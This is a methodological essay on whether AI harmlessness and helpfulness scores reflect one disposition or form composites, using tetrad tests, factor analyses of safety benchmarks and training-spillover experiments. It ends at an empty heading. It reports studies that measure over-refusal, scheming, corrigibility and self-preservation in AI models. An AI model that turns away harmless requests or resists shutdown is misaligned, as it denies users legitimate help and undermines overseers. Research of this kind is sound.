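The three objects can lead to different verdicts on the same event. Suppose a user asks how to poison a neighbor, and the AI model willingly complies but gets the chemistry so wrong that the recipe would hurt nobody. The response's content is harmless, but the disposition behind it is not, because a better-informed AI model with the same disposition would have helped with a murder. The AI model has also broken any standard that requires it to refuse. Now suppose a separate filter blocks the request before it reaches the AI model. The user gets a harmless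 response and the system as a whole meets the standard, but the evaluator learns nothing about the AI model's disposition.

Each object also suggests a measurement model. The reflective model is the natural one to try for a disposition, though the disposition may not exist.

The features of a response determine its quality, so its quality can't cause them. For example, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, propose measuring how far a text demeans social groups by counting patterns such as equating a group with an animal or a disease, and then adding up the counts. The patterns define demeaning text, so the sum is a composite. However, a judge who likes a response overall may score it higher on every item. The scores then have a common cause, but it is the judge's impression rather than a property of the response.

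Conformity with a standard is also a composite, because keeping a standard consists of keeping its clauses.

People who endorse "the AI should not cause harm" are endorsing a standard. They probably also hope that the AI model has a disposition to behave well in situations nobody listed. A rubric's author can make claims about both the standard and the disposition, but should state the claims separately because they need different evidence.

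### Four questions about harmlessness

Jarvis, MacKenzie and Podsakoff (2003) proposed criteria for choosing between the models. Muñoz (2025), in *A formative measurement validation methodology for survey questionnaires*, restates them as steps for survey writers. The criteria can be reduced to four questions for a rubric.

| Criterion | Question | Answer if reflective | Answer if formative |
|---|---|---|---|
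| Direction of causation | Does the construct cause the behaviors, or do the behaviors cause or define the construct? | The construct causes them | They cause or define it |
| Interchangeability | Would dropping an item change what the construct means? | No | Usually |
| Covariation | Do the items have to rise and fall together? | Yes | No |
| Causes and effects | Do the items have the same causes and the same consequences? | Yes | Not necessarily |

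Imagining a change that affects only one item can clarify the direction of causation. If a developer adds a filter that deletes names and addresses from every answer, the score on the privacy item goes up. The system is then more harmless by definition if harmlessness means conformity with the five-item standard, but not if it means a disposition, because the AI model itself hasn't changed. Of the five items, the three refusals are the most likely to share a disposition, since a tendency to recognize and decline dangerous requests could plausibly cause all of them. If that tendency is too strong, it also leads to over-refusal, but there is no obvious reason it would affect how the model handles private data.

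Whether the refusals are interchangeable depends on the construct. If the construct is how readily an AI model declines dangerous requests, dropping the fraud item changes little, because the weapons and poisoning items remain. But if the construct is the set of protections the public asked for, the rubric would then omit one of them. The health question and the privacy item have no substitute under either construct.

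Muñoz stresses that items may correlate under either model, but only a reflective model requires them to. An expected correlation is therefore weak evidence for a reflective model, while good reasons to expect none are strong evidence against it. The refusals should rise together, but there is no basis for a prediction about privacy.

If AI models over-refuse, their scores on the health question will probably fall as their refusals rise, but a negative correlation doesn't rule out a common factor. In the invented data, a factor with loadings of about 0.89 on each of the three refusal items and −0.56 on the health question reproduces every correlation among the four items (0.89 × −0.56 is about −0.5). This factor is better called caution. It can't be harmlessness as the rubric defines it, because it rises when a model turns away a worried parent, while the rubric awards the point for answering.

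The last question covers both causes and consequences. General training in refusing dangerous requests would probably raise all three refusal scores, so the refusals share at least one cause. Their consequences differ, since one prevents violence and another prevents financial loss. Muñoz postpones this criterion until the main data are in, but a rubric writer can predict the answer before then.

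Even the refusals, which are the strongest case for a reflective model, get mixed answers. Jarvis says that contradictory answers usually mean the researcher hasn't defined the construct adequately, and that seems right here. The questions are easier to answer for two separate constructs. If the construct is a tendency to refuse dangerous requests, the refusals fit a reflective model on every criterion except shared consequences. That exception matters mainly for predicting particular harms, as in VanderWeele's objection to latent variables. If the construct is the endorsed standard, all five behaviors define it, none can replace another, and they may or may not correlate.

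### The same questions about helpfulness

A short rubric for helpfulness might award points if the AI model completes the task, is accurate, is clear, and answers the need behind the question. These items may well correlate, but a formative model still suits them better than a reflective one.

Roy and colleagues describe a customer service answer that fluently says electronics can be returned within 60 days, when the shop's policy allows 30. A judge with a vague rubric may give it a high score because it is clear and seems to complete the task, but a customer who relies on it could miss the deadline. Clarity can't make up for inaccuracy, so the two items aren't interchangeable. Clarity would have helped make the answer helpful if it had been accurate, but helpfulness didn't cause the clarity.

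Yet a more capable AI model will probably complete more tasks, make fewer mistakes and write more clearly. So the items should correlate across AI models and share a cause, as a reflective model requires. The conflict again comes from mixing two objects, the response and the AI model. The four items make up a response's helpfulness, but they may also be signs of an AI model's general capability. An evaluator who fits a reflective model to them could measure capability and call it helpfulness.

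The item about the user's need is the hardest to place. Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, argue that keeping rapport with users and telling them the truth often go together, but conflict when the truth challenges what a user believes. For example, someone who asks whether their business plan is any good may be hoping for reassurance. An item that rewards reassurance will sometimes conflict with the accuracy item, while one that rewards giving the user what they need to decide whether to invest will mostly agree with it. The writer can't say whether the two items should correlate until the scoring rule specifies which kind of response to reward. Li and colleagues offer one way to distinguish them. They define a response as sycophantic only if the user has signaled a view, the response shifts toward it, and the shift makes the response less truthful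 or less critical, so warmth alone doesn't qualify.

Muñoz accepts that some constructs fit either model and lets researchers choose whichever serves their purpose. Chang and colleagues go further and deny that constructs are inherently reflective or formative. On their realist view, the same indicators can be reflective for one construct and formative for another. A rubric writer therefore chooses which claim to make with the items.

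Muñoz advises researchers who take over a standardized questionnaire to treat all its constructs as reflective, which is risky for rubrics. In another post for the Office of Scale Research, Jarvis reports that almost 30% of 1,192 constructs in four leading marketing journals had the wrong model, and that in most of those cases researchers had defined the construct formatively but modeled it reflectively. These are the reviewers' own judgments, and Chang and colleagues object that such reviews override what researchers thought they were measuring. Still, if experts can disagree about nearly a third of published constructs, an evaluator who borrows an existing safety benchmark should ask the four questions again.

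### Reflective subscales inside a composite

For many values the most natural answer is a structure with two levels. At the lower level, each narrow behavior has its own set of prompts, which serve as reflective indicators of a tendency. At the upper level, the overall value is a composite of those tendencies:

xᵢⱼ = λᵢⱼηⱼ + εᵢⱼ

C = w₁η₁ + w₂η₂ + w₃η₃

Here xᵢⱼ is the score on prompt i in subscale j, and ηⱼ is the tendency that this subscale measures. For harmlessness, η₁ could be refusing dangerous requests, measured with prompts about weapons, fraud and poisoning, η₂ could be answering harmless questions that sound dangerous, and η₃ could be protecting private data. The composite C is their weighted sum, with weights w₁, w₂ and w₃. Since ηⱼ can't be observed, an evaluator would usually substitute the subscale's average score, as Muñoz recommends for small pilot studies. Jarvis warns that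 averages carry measurement error into later analyses, though this error should be small if each subscale has many prompts.

This is close to Edwards's proposal to measure each part reflectively, except that overall harmlessness remains a composite and needs no indicators of its own. It differs from a single list that mixes reflective and formative indicators, which Jarvis regards as a sign that the researcher was unclear about the concept. Wallach and colleagues also allow for this approach, noting that an indicator can itself be a latent variable, which researchers then have to take through the whole process of definition and measurement.

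The main argument for the two-level structure is that it removes most of the conflicting answers. Prompts about poisoning are interchangeable and should correlate, but privacy can't stand in for refusal and doesn't have to correlate with it. Another argument is political. Wallach and colleagues want users, policymakers and marginalized groups to help debate what a concept means, which is difficult if its meaning can only be found in the scoring materials. With two levels, participants can debate whether privacy belongs in harmlessness and how much it should count without reading fifty prompts about medical records.

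With this structure, someone still has to decide where one subscale ends and the next begins. The three refusals account for 60% of the points in a five-item rubric with one point per item, but only a third if they become one of three equal subscales, and participants may not have wanted that change. It is also a guess that the items within each subscale share a cause. Responses to prompts about medical records and passwords may have different causes, in which case "protects private data" is a composite. The upper level doesn't explain why the subscales are related. If caution raises the first subscale and lowers the second, a developer can improve one while worsening the other, and the total stays the same.

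### What a wrong choice costs

Jarvis, MacKenzie and Podsakoff used simulated data to estimate how much choosing the wrong model distorts results. In their simulated population, four indicators determine a construct, which affects other constructs. They analyzed samples from that population as if the construct had caused the four indicators. In a 2005 paper quoted by Chang and colleagues, the same three researchers reported that this mistake can inflate estimated effects by up to 400% or deflate them by up to 80%, and warned that common fit statistics often fail to reveal it.

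Aguirre-Urreta and Marakas (2012), in *Revisiting Bias Due to Construct Misspecification*, repeated the simulation and traced most of the distortion to the units. When the indicators correlated at 0.10, the wrong model estimated a true effect of 0.30 as 1.76, an error of 487%. These are unstandardized coefficients, which give the change in the outcome per unit of the construct, and a latent variable has no natural unit. From their figures, the construct has a standard deviation of about 2.4 in the correct model and 0.44 in the wrong one. One unit therefore covers more of the construct's variation in the wrong model, so the effect per unit is larger. In standardized form, where every variable has a standard deviation of 1, the true effect was 0.71 and the estimate 0.76, an error of 7%. They also fitted a correct model to 100,000 simulated cases with different choices of unit. The unstandardized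 effect ranged from 0.22 to 4.22, while the standardized effect was always 0.63.

The one exception was when the construct with the wrong model was an outcome, not a cause. The standardized effect on it came out 30% to 69% too low, and in the worst case the analysis detected the effect in only 27% of samples of 500, although the correct model always detected it. In the simulated population, the cause raised the construct without changing any of its four indicators. A reflective model can't represent this, because it requires anything that raises the construct to raise the indicators too. Chang and colleagues attribute the loss of fit in such models to the design, and *Design Effects on Findings in Simulations Comparing Formative and Reflective Measurement Specifications* (2016) calls the exception an artifact. AI developers mostly want to know whether a change in training affected harmlessness,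 which is an effect on an outcome, but this situation can't arise with a composite rubric, where the total changes only if an item does.

Jarvis and her coauthors replied that the consequences were "exactly as dire as previously thought" and had never concerned standardized estimates. *Design Effects* counters that the unstandardized differences are uninterpretable because changing the unit can make them arbitrarily large or small. The critics have the better argument here. Chang and colleagues add that the earlier simulations could only favor the formative model, because the simulated populations were formative. They built populations that both models fit perfectly, with items correlating at 0.50, and the two models gave much the same standardized effects. The reflective analyses always produced a usable solution, whereas nearly 16% of the formative ones failed with samples of 250. These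 results are reassuring for constructs whose items correlate well, but the five harmlessness items do not correlate well as a set.

Petter, Rai and Straub (2012), in *The Critical Importance of Construct Measurement Specification*, argue that choosing the wrong model changes what the construct means, whatever the size of the coefficients. A reflective model keeps what the indicators have in common, while a formative model also keeps what is unique to each. In the invented data, an evaluator who fits one factor to all five items will get the caution factor, which has a loading of zero on privacy, so leaking medical records would not lower an AI model's score.

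### Why AI evaluation papers rarely state a model

Answering four questions takes little work compared with running an evaluation, but few papers on AI evaluation record the answers. Wallach, Desai and Pangakis (2024), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, distinguish the broad idea behind a concept, an explicit definition of it, the instruments for measuring it, and the measurements. They write that machine learning researchers appear to skip the definition and go straight from the broad idea to the instruments. In the 2025 version of the argument, the definition must explain how the concept "either causes or is defined by observable phenomena", which is the choice between a reflective model and a composite. Researchers who skip the definition never face that choice, and nothing later forces them to make it, because they can average the scores on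 a benchmark without any view about what causes them.

Wallach and colleagues argue a position without counting papers. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) offer more systematic support in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They reviewed the papers behind 56 benchmarks to find out what each was supposed to measure, and found the descriptions often vague and inconsistent. To compare the benchmarks, they had to group them under labels, many of which they made up. For example, they put one benchmark for "safety discrimination capabilities" and another described as a "content safety dataset" under "safety detection".

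Without a stated measurement model, a reader can't tell how much the usual criteria for validity should count. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) explains that a benchmark has content validity if its tasks cover all the important aspects of a phenomenon, and convergent validity if its results correlate with those of tests for similar phenomena. For a composite, missing content is the more serious failure, and low correlations among its parts may not be a failure at all. Desai and colleagues face this problem with their own results, where a low correlation between two benchmarks with the same label could mean that one of them is invalid, or that both are valid and their authors understood the concept differently.

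Formal models could help, but *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) argues that earlier attempts at them lacked the right mix of social and computer science, despite several position papers calling for more rigor. A rubric's author can supply the missing definition without a formal model. For the five-item rubric, it could read: "Harmlessness is defined by these five behaviors, which participants endorsed, and the score does not cover any others."

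## Testing for a common factor in scores from many AI models

A rubric's author who adopts that definition makes no prediction about how the five behaviors correlate. If the author instead claims that one disposition causes all five, the claim implies a pattern of correlations that evaluators can test for with scores from many AI models. They build a table with one row per model and one column per indicator, calculate the correlation between every pair of columns, and check whether a single factor can reproduce all the correlations. If it can, the indicators are *unidimensional*.

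### The tetrad condition

In a reflective model with one factor, the correlation between two items is the product of their loadings. There are three ways to split four items into two pairs. If an evaluator multiplies the correlation in one pair by the correlation in the other, each of the four loadings appears exactly once in the result, so all three splits give the same number:

σ₁₂σ₃₄ = σ₁₃σ₂₄ = σ₁₄σ₂₃ = λ₁λ₂λ₃λ₄

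Here σ₁₂ is the covariance of items 1 and 2, which equals their correlation if both items have a variance of 1. The difference between two of these products is a tetrad difference, and psychometricians say that the tetrads vanish when all the differences are zero.

For the first four items of the invented rubric, all three products are 0.8 × −0.5, or −0.4. For any set of four that includes the privacy item, all three products are zero because each contains a correlation of zero. The tetrads are therefore zero for every set, and one factor fits the data exactly. Its loadings are 0.89 on each of the three refusals, −0.56 on the health question and 0 on privacy.

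A rubric with two refusal items and two privacy items could easily fail the test for a single common factor. Suppose the two items in each pair correlate at 0.64, while each refusal item correlates with each privacy item at 0.32. The product of the two within-pair correlations is then 0.41, and the two products of cross-pair correlations are both 0.10, so only one of the three equalities holds. According to *Learning Measurement Models for Unobserved Variables* (2012), this pattern is expected when two latent variables cause two items each.

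In real data the products always differ a little by chance, so evaluators need a statistical test. *A generalized tetrad constraint for testing conditional independence given a latent variable* (2025) credits Bollen with extending the test in 1990 to several tetrads at once and to scores that don't follow a normal distribution.

Vanishing tetrads do not prove that the items have a single cause. *Learning Measurement Models for Unobserved Variables* also points out that tetrads vanish if one latent variable causes three of the items and another causes the fourth, however the two variables are related. For example, the health question might depend on how much medical knowledge an AI model will share. If the question's loading on that second variable is 0.8, and the variable correlates at −0.7 with the factor behind the refusals, the correlations are the same as before, because 0.8 × −0.7 is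 −0.56.

The tetrads can vanish even when no single factor is possible. Four items that all correlate with each other at −0.3 pass the test, since each product of two correlations is 0.09. But the formula for a squared loading, r₁₂r₁₃/r₂₃, gives −0.3, and no real number has a negative square. A full test therefore also has to check inequalities, which *Algebraic tests of general Gaussian latent tree models* (2018) lists alongside the tetrads.

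### Naming the factor

The factor that fits the rubric so well is the caution described earlier (strictness in refusing), not harmlessness. A perfect fit shows only that one variable can account for the correlations, not what that variable is.

The fit also does not establish that this variable is what affects people, which VanderWeele would call the structural claim. *A statistical test to reject the structural interpretation of a latent factor* (2020) explains how to test that claim with a variable from outside the rubric, such as an outcome. If the items are related to the outcome only through the factor, each item's correlation with the outcome must equal its loading times a constant that is the same for every item.

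In the invented data, each refusal correlates at −0.3 with receiving few complaints, so the multiplier is −0.3/0.89, or about −0.34. The health question should then correlate with few complaints at −0.34 × −0.56, or 0.19, and privacy should not correlate with them at all. In the data, these correlations are 0.6 and 0.4. The factor therefore perfectly explains the correlations among the items but not their correlations with few complaints. The paper cautions that rejecting a common factor in this way doesn't show which other causal structure is right.

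### Evidence for one dominant dimension

Four studies from 2026 looked for common factors in the safety behavior of real AI models. Petrova and Burden (2026), in *Pressure Reveals Character*, make the strongest claim for a single factor. They tested 24 models from nine developers on 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviors in six categories: honesty, safety, non-manipulation, robustness to attack, corrigibility (accepting human correction) and scheming. Many scenarios put pressure on the model over several turns. In one, a user with a flawed business plan claims experience at a startup accelerator, and the model passes if it stands by its criticism. An LLM judge, Claude Opus 4.5, scored each conversation from 1 to 5.

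Petrova and Burden analyzed the scores with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the scores that varies most across AI models, then the most variable sum uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The first component explained 60.2% of the variance and the second only 7.8%. About 95% of the correlations between behaviors were positive, with a mean of 0.54, and internal consistency was very high. They conclude that alignment is a unified construct, comparable to general intelligence in people.

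Self-preservation had a loading of −0.113 on the first component, while the other 36 behaviors had positive loadings. A score of 5 means that the AI model handled the scenario well, so a negative loading would suggest that models with better general alignment are more inclined to preserve themselves, the opposite of what Petrova and Burden suggest. With 24 AI models, −0.113 is too close to zero to support either conclusion. It does suggest that an AI model's general score is a poor predictor of its behavior when someone threatens to shut it down.

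Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, examined a much narrower range of behavior with far more data. They used MultiJail, a set of 315 requests in 18 categories of harm, each written in ten languages. They collected ten responses to every version from each of 61 AI model configurations, about 1.9 million in all, and used GPT-5.2 to judge how safe each one was.

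Their main statistic was the ratio of the first eigenvalue to the second. An eigenvalue is the variance that a component explains, in units where each item contributes 1. They had decided to treat safety as one dimension only if the ratio exceeded 3, and on MultiJail it was 7.37. They conclude that AI models refuse different harms mainly through a shared mechanism. On XSafety, another multilingual set with 14 categories, the ratio for 53 of the configurations was 3.31, which they call borderline.

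The weaker result may partly reflect chance variation in individual responses, because Zhang and colleagues collected only one response to each XSafety prompt. When they simulated data with exactly one true factor, the first component explained 24% of the variance with one response per prompt and 73% with ten.

Neither MultiJail result distinguishes good judgment from strictness. Native speakers who checked the translations noticed a request that seemed harmless, about how to stop criminals from using one's credit card information. GPT-5.2 then rated all 315 requests and judged 45 to be harmless or mostly harmless. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that an AI model may get credit for safety when it refuses such requests.

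### Evidence for several dimensions

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, included tests that penalize refusing too much. They collected responses from 192 AI models to eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 items. Because each item is either passed or failed, they used a version of the reflective model designed for such data:

P(pass) = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

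P is the probability that an AI model passes an item. The latent variable θ (theta) is the AI model's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a is its discrimination, or how sharply the chance of passing rises with ability. An AI model passes an item half the time when its ability equals the item's difficulty. Discrimination works much like a loading, since an item with zero discrimination gives no information about θ.

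They estimated each AI model's ability separately on eight benchmarks, then ran a factor analysis on the estimates for the 134 models with complete scores. One factor explained 47% of the variance and fitted badly. Its RMSEA, a measure of misfit that should conventionally be below 0.06, was 0.32. Three factors explained 77% and fitted well by another index, the CFI, which was 0.97, above the usual threshold of 0.95.

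The first factor, which Fonseca Rivera and colleagues call refusal strictness, looks much like the one in the invented rubric. Three benchmarks of harmful requests are at one end, and OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards AI models for answering harmless requests that look dangerous, is at the other. Abilities on OR-Bench-Hard had correlations between −0.67 and −0.77 with abilities on two of the three harmful-request benchmarks, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench. When the researchers fitted a single dimension to the individual items, the average loadings were 0.92 for HarmBench, 0.90 for SORRY-Bench and −0.64 for OR-Bench-Hard.

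The second factor, truthfulness, was almost uncorrelated with refusal strictness (0.01). One of the refusal benchmarks correlated at −0.56 with TruthfulQA, a test of whether AI models repeat common falsehoods. The third factor is less certain. Some criteria favored two factors and others three, and RMSEA, a measure of model fit, never reached the level for close fit. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues consider only the finding of at least two factors robust.

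Desai and colleagues studied 53 AI models and 56 benchmarks, which they had grouped under labels. They dropped four benchmarks on which the top models barely differed from the median and four with formatting problems, then compared how the remaining 48 ranked the models. Benchmarks with the same capability label, such as reasoning, usually gave similar rankings. Among benchmarks labeled as refusal, safety detection or bias, many pairs had near-zero or negative correlations.

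They also checked whether one latent trait could predict responses to a pair of benchmarks as well as two separate traits. Separate traits helped most when one benchmark tested refusal and the other over-refusal, raising the AUC (0.5 for random guessing, 1 for perfect prediction) by 0.062, compared with 0.021 for two refusal benchmarks. This doesn't rule out a single factor like the one in the rubric, because the shared-trait model can't represent an inverse relationship. It would predict poorly even if strictness alone drove both scores, raising one and lowering the other.

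### The choice of behaviors

The studies disagree partly because they cover different behaviors. The invented data can illustrate how much this matters.

| Items included | Variance explained by first component | First eigenvalue divided by second |
|---|---|---|
| Three refusals | 87% | 13 |
| Three refusals and the health question | 74% | 4.8 |
| All five items | 60% | 3.0 |

One factor reproduces the correlations exactly in every row, but the share of variance falls from 87% to 60% as the rubric gets broader. The ratio for all five items is 2.98, so a single dimension would narrowly fail Zhang and colleagues' rule.

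Zhang and colleagues' study is closest to the first row, because it covers only responses to requests that are supposed to be harmful. A strong common factor among refusals is plausible and compatible with what Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found. Such a factor would support a claim about refusing dangerous requests, but not about harmlessness in general.

The range of behaviors doesn't explain Petrova and Burden's result as easily, because they tested a wide range. However, none of their six categories is devoted to over-refusal, the behavior most likely to vary in the opposite direction from the others. Their 60.2% is also weaker evidence of a common factor than it may seem, since the invented rubric has almost the same figure even though one of its five items is unrelated to all the others.

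*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* notes that a factor model makes a testable claim about the data, whereas principal component analysis does not. The latter produces a first component for any set of scores. Petrova and Burden established that one component is dominant, while Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested whether one factor was enough. Both findings could be true of the same data.

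### The choice of AI models

Petrova and Burden analyzed scores for 37 behaviors from 24 AI models. When behaviors outnumber models, chance correlations can produce a large component, so they compared their results with random data. The dominant component had an eigenvalue of 22.28, compared with a threshold of 5.34 (about 14% of the variance) from the random data. It is therefore very unlikely to be an accident of the small sample.

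The small sample is a bigger problem for the claim that there are no other factors. Suppose four of the 37 behaviors correlated perfectly with one another and with none of the rest. They would form a separate dimension, but its eigenvalue would be 4, below the threshold. Petrova and Burden acknowledge that the factor structure may be unstable and call for replication with more AI models.

Zhang and colleagues' 61 configurations may contain less information than 61 different models would, because they come from only 16 base models, each run at up to four settings that control how random the responses are. When they repeated their main analysis with one configuration per base model, they got almost the same ranking. That makes the ranking more credible, but 16 models is a small sample for deciding how many dimensions safety has.

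*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem with more than 4,000 entries on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of AI models. Many entries are modified, merged or compressed versions of a few original models. Treating them as independent makes the results look more precise than they are and lets the largest families of related models dominate the factors.

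It is also unclear what population these AI models represent. Psychologists who study people can at least try to draw a random sample of adults. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* points out that developers may release only the AI models that do well in internal tests, and that the available models change quickly. A factor found in this year's releases may be absent from next year's.

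*Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) shows that a moderate correlation can largely disappear when more AI models are added. Capability and misalignment correlated at −0.45 in the original 21 models, 0.07 in the 19 added models, and −0.16 in all 40.

### Shared judges and scoring formats

Scores can also correlate because evaluators used the same method to obtain them. Psychometricians call the variation that comes from the method "method variance". Suppose an LLM judge gives some AI models higher scores because of their writing style, and this bias accounts for 30% of the variance in each of the fraud and privacy scores. The two sets of scores will then correlate at 0.3 even if the behaviors are unrelated. A judge that lowers every AI model's score by the same amount doesn't cause this problem, because subtracting a constant leaves the correlations unchanged.

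Petrova and Burden used one judge for all 37 behaviors. They compared its scores with people's scores on 50 scenarios and found a correlation of 0.84. That is good agreement, but the judge's remaining errors could still favor the same AI models on every behavior. People and the judge also often gave different reasons for their scores, especially for failures.

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* found an error of this kind. LLM judges' ratings of AI models agreed with the models' self-reports, while people's ratings of the same responses did not. Averaging several LLM judges doesn't remove a bias they share. The judges also relied more on length than people did when rating verbosity (the correlation between length and rating was 0.87 for the judges and 0.44 for people).

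A judge who scores several items for one response can introduce a halo effect, in which an overall impression affects every score. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) therefore relies mainly on judgments of one criterion at a time. This helps with a rubric, but it can't remove a judge's preference for an AI model's style, which affects the scores of every response from that model.

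LLM judges may be no more prone to halo effects than people. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared them with trained human raters who scored different traits of the same essays. After accounting for overall essay quality, no LLM judge had a larger halo effect than the more affected of the two human raters. The paper also warns against treating every high correlation between traits as a halo effect, because good writers tend to be good at several things.

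Desai and colleagues tried to estimate the influence of scoring format directly. They took pairs of benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, and predicted how strongly the scores would correlate from whether the two benchmarks shared a label and whether they shared a scoring format. The coefficient for format was 0.275, about twice the 0.138 for label. When they distinguished only between LLM judges and all other formats, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and a shared label no longer predicted higher correlations.

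These numbers may exaggerate the effect of format, which is hard to separate from the effect of subject. Refusal benchmarks often use LLM judges, while reasoning benchmarks often have answers that a program can check. A better clue comes from a multiple-choice refusal benchmark, whose rankings were closer to those of other multiple-choice tests than to those of refusal tests with LLM judges. Similarly, two versions of the same bias benchmark about different social groups agreed more than different bias benchmarks about the same group.

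Method variance can create extra factors as well as a single dominant one. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues named their third factor "contextual harm", but the two benchmarks that define it, AdvBench and Health-ORSC, are the only two of the eight that they scored by matching text strings. AdvBench consists of harmful requests, so it might have been expected to load on the same factor as the other refusal benchmarks. The shared scoring method explains the third factor at least as well as a shared focus on context does.

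### General capability

A dominant factor could also reflect differences in capability between AI models. Petrova and Burden compared their general alignment scores with a capability index from the research group Epoch AI. Across the 19 AI models with both scores, the correlation was 0.72, so the two measures share about 52% of their variance.

A rough calculation shows how this could affect individual behaviors. A component that explains 60.2% of the variance has a typical loading of about 0.78. If capability is related to the behaviors only through this component, it should correlate with a typical behavior at 0.78 × 0.72, or 0.56. Capability alone would then produce a correlation of 0.56², or 0.31, between two behaviors. Controlling for capability would reduce the average correlation from 0.54 to about 0.33. Much of the correlation would remain, but the case for a single alignment factor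 would be considerably weaker.

Capability can cause good behavior without any disposition to avoid harm. A more capable AI model may be better at recognizing that a series of innocent-looking chemistry questions is really a request for help making a bomb. The same ability would make the model more dangerous if it helped. Capability can also affect test scores for reasons unrelated to the behavior the test is named for. Desai and colleagues discuss a bias benchmark with a question about which of two people, a man and a woman who go to the gym, is strong. The question doesn't give enough information to answer. An AI model that doesn't notice this may name the man because it is sexist or because it reasons badly. AI models' rankings on this benchmark were more similar to their rankings on reasoning tests than to their rankings on other bias tests.

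*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* examined the same issue for reasoning tasks. Controlling for model size reduced the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48. The thesis also argues that including size in a factor model removes a misleading dominant factor. But that factor broke up in much the same way when the factor model used transformed scores and left out size. The factor may therefore look dominant partly because the analysis of untransformed scores assumes that they rise in a straight line with ability, when they level off near 0% and 100%.

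Evaluators can't measure harmlessness just by removing the effect of capability from safety scores. Developers with large budgets may train their AI models harder for both capability and safety, so controlling for capability could also remove some of the effect of safety training. Capability also doesn't determine safety. *Safety, or Just Capability?* reports on three models with similar capability scores but safety scores of 0.99 (o3-mini), 0.70 (Grok-4.3) and 0.19 (DeepSeek-V3).

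### What correlations cannot establish

Even thousands of independent AI models and perfect judges would not remove the main limit on these studies, which is that different causes can produce the same correlations. Suppose developers train each kind of refusal separately, and those with larger safety budgets provide more examples of every kind. If z is the budget, the scores could follow the equation

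xᵢ = 0.89z + εᵢ

This has the same form as the reflective equation, except that the common cause is the developer's budget instead of a disposition in the AI model. The three refusals correlate at 0.8 across AI models, and one factor fits them perfectly, even though they could be unconnected inside each model. Petrova and Burden acknowledge that similar training across developers might explain their result.

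A network like the one Van der Maas and colleagues proposed for human intelligence could produce the same pattern if training an AI model to refuse weapons requests made it slightly more likely to refuse fraud requests, and vice versa.

A rubric can be a composite even when its scores are highly correlated, because that depends only on how the evaluator calculates the total. Hardy and colleagues present several scoring structures in pairs that differ only in whether the scores cause the construct or the construct causes the scores. Statistical fit can also fail to distinguish between latent structures. Hardy and colleagues fitted six to the leaderboard data, and five had RMSEA values between 0.04 and 0.06.

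A bad fit is more informative than a good one, but only about some claims. If refusal and truthfulness are uncorrelated across AI models, and the measurements are good, a single disposition can't explain why the models differ on both. A composite can still include both. Desai and colleagues make this point about their own study, noting that the five signs in the Apgar score need not correlate and that weak correlations among safety benchmarks may reflect the nature of the concept rather than poor measurement.

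In the five-item rubric, the zero correlation between privacy and the refusals is evidence against a general disposition to avoid harm, but it is not a reason to remove privacy from a standard that people endorsed. The refusals correlate strongly with one another, but this does not show whether they share a disposition. Testing that requires changing one refusal in a single AI model and checking whether the others change too.

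## Testing for a common cause by changing one behavior

Suppose a developer trains one AI model to refuse more weapons requests. If refusals of weapons, fraud and poisoning requests correlate across AI models only because richer developers train each kind separately, fraud and poisoning refusals won't change, since the experiment doesn't vary budgets. If one disposition causes all three kinds of refusal and the training strengthens it, fraud and poisoning refusals will rise too. The experiment can separate these two explanations even though both fit the same correlations. It also measures change within one AI model, which is what a claim about a disposition is about.

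### The rank-one prediction

The reflective model predicts how large these changes should be. In the equation xᵢ = λᵢη + εᵢ, suppose that training on behavior i changes the latent variable η by δᵢ (delta) and affects nothing else. The score on any behavior j then changes by

S(i→j) = λⱼδᵢ

S(i→j) is the spillover from i to j, and S(i→i) is the direct effect on the trained behavior. Multiplying the spillovers in the two directions gives

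S(i→j) × S(j→i) = λⱼδᵢ × λᵢδⱼ = λᵢδᵢ × λⱼδⱼ = S(i→i) × S(j→j)

So for any two behaviors, the product of the two spillovers must equal the product of the two direct effects. In a table of all the changes, with a row for each trained behavior and a column for each measured one, every row is a multiple of the same list of numbers, so the table has *rank one*.

Suppose that training on weapons refusals raises the invented rubric's caution factor by 1, so each score changes by its loading on that factor. Suppose also that training on fraud refusals raises caution by 0.5 and training on the health question lowers it by 1.

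| Behavior trained | Change in weapons refusals | Change in fraud refusals | Change in answers to health question | Change in privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons refusals | +0.89 | +0.89 | −0.56 | 0 |
| Fraud refusals | +0.45 | +0.45 | −0.28 | 0 |
| Answers to health question | −0.89 | −0.89 | +0.56 | 0 |

The second row is half the first, and the third is the first with its signs reversed. The spillovers between weapons refusals and the health question, −0.56 and −0.89, have the same product as the direct effects, 0.89 and 0.56, which is 0.5. The privacy score doesn't change in any row, so if some training raised it, that training must have worked through something other than caution.

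A composite makes no such prediction. A developer could raise the privacy score without changing the other four, and the total would rise by that increase times the privacy item's weight. The parts of a composite may also affect one another, so spillover isn't evidence against it either, and the test can count against only the reflective model.

The test in *A statistical test to reject the structural interpretation* works for interventions as well as for outcomes. With an untreated group and at least two interventions, researchers don't need to estimate the loadings. The paper applied this version to the Satisfaction with Life Scale, using groups defined by mortality and exercise in place of interventions. The test strongly rejected a single latent variable.

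The condition on direct effects is strict because training on weapons refusals might strengthen a shared disposition and also teach the AI model something about weapons alone, which would make the direct effect larger than λᵢδᵢ. Even then, the spillovers onto untrained behaviors should be proportional. For two trained behaviors i and j and two others k and m, S(i→k) × S(j→m) should equal S(i→m) × S(j→k). An evaluator who expects such specific effects can test only the spillovers.

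### Spillover among 24 traits

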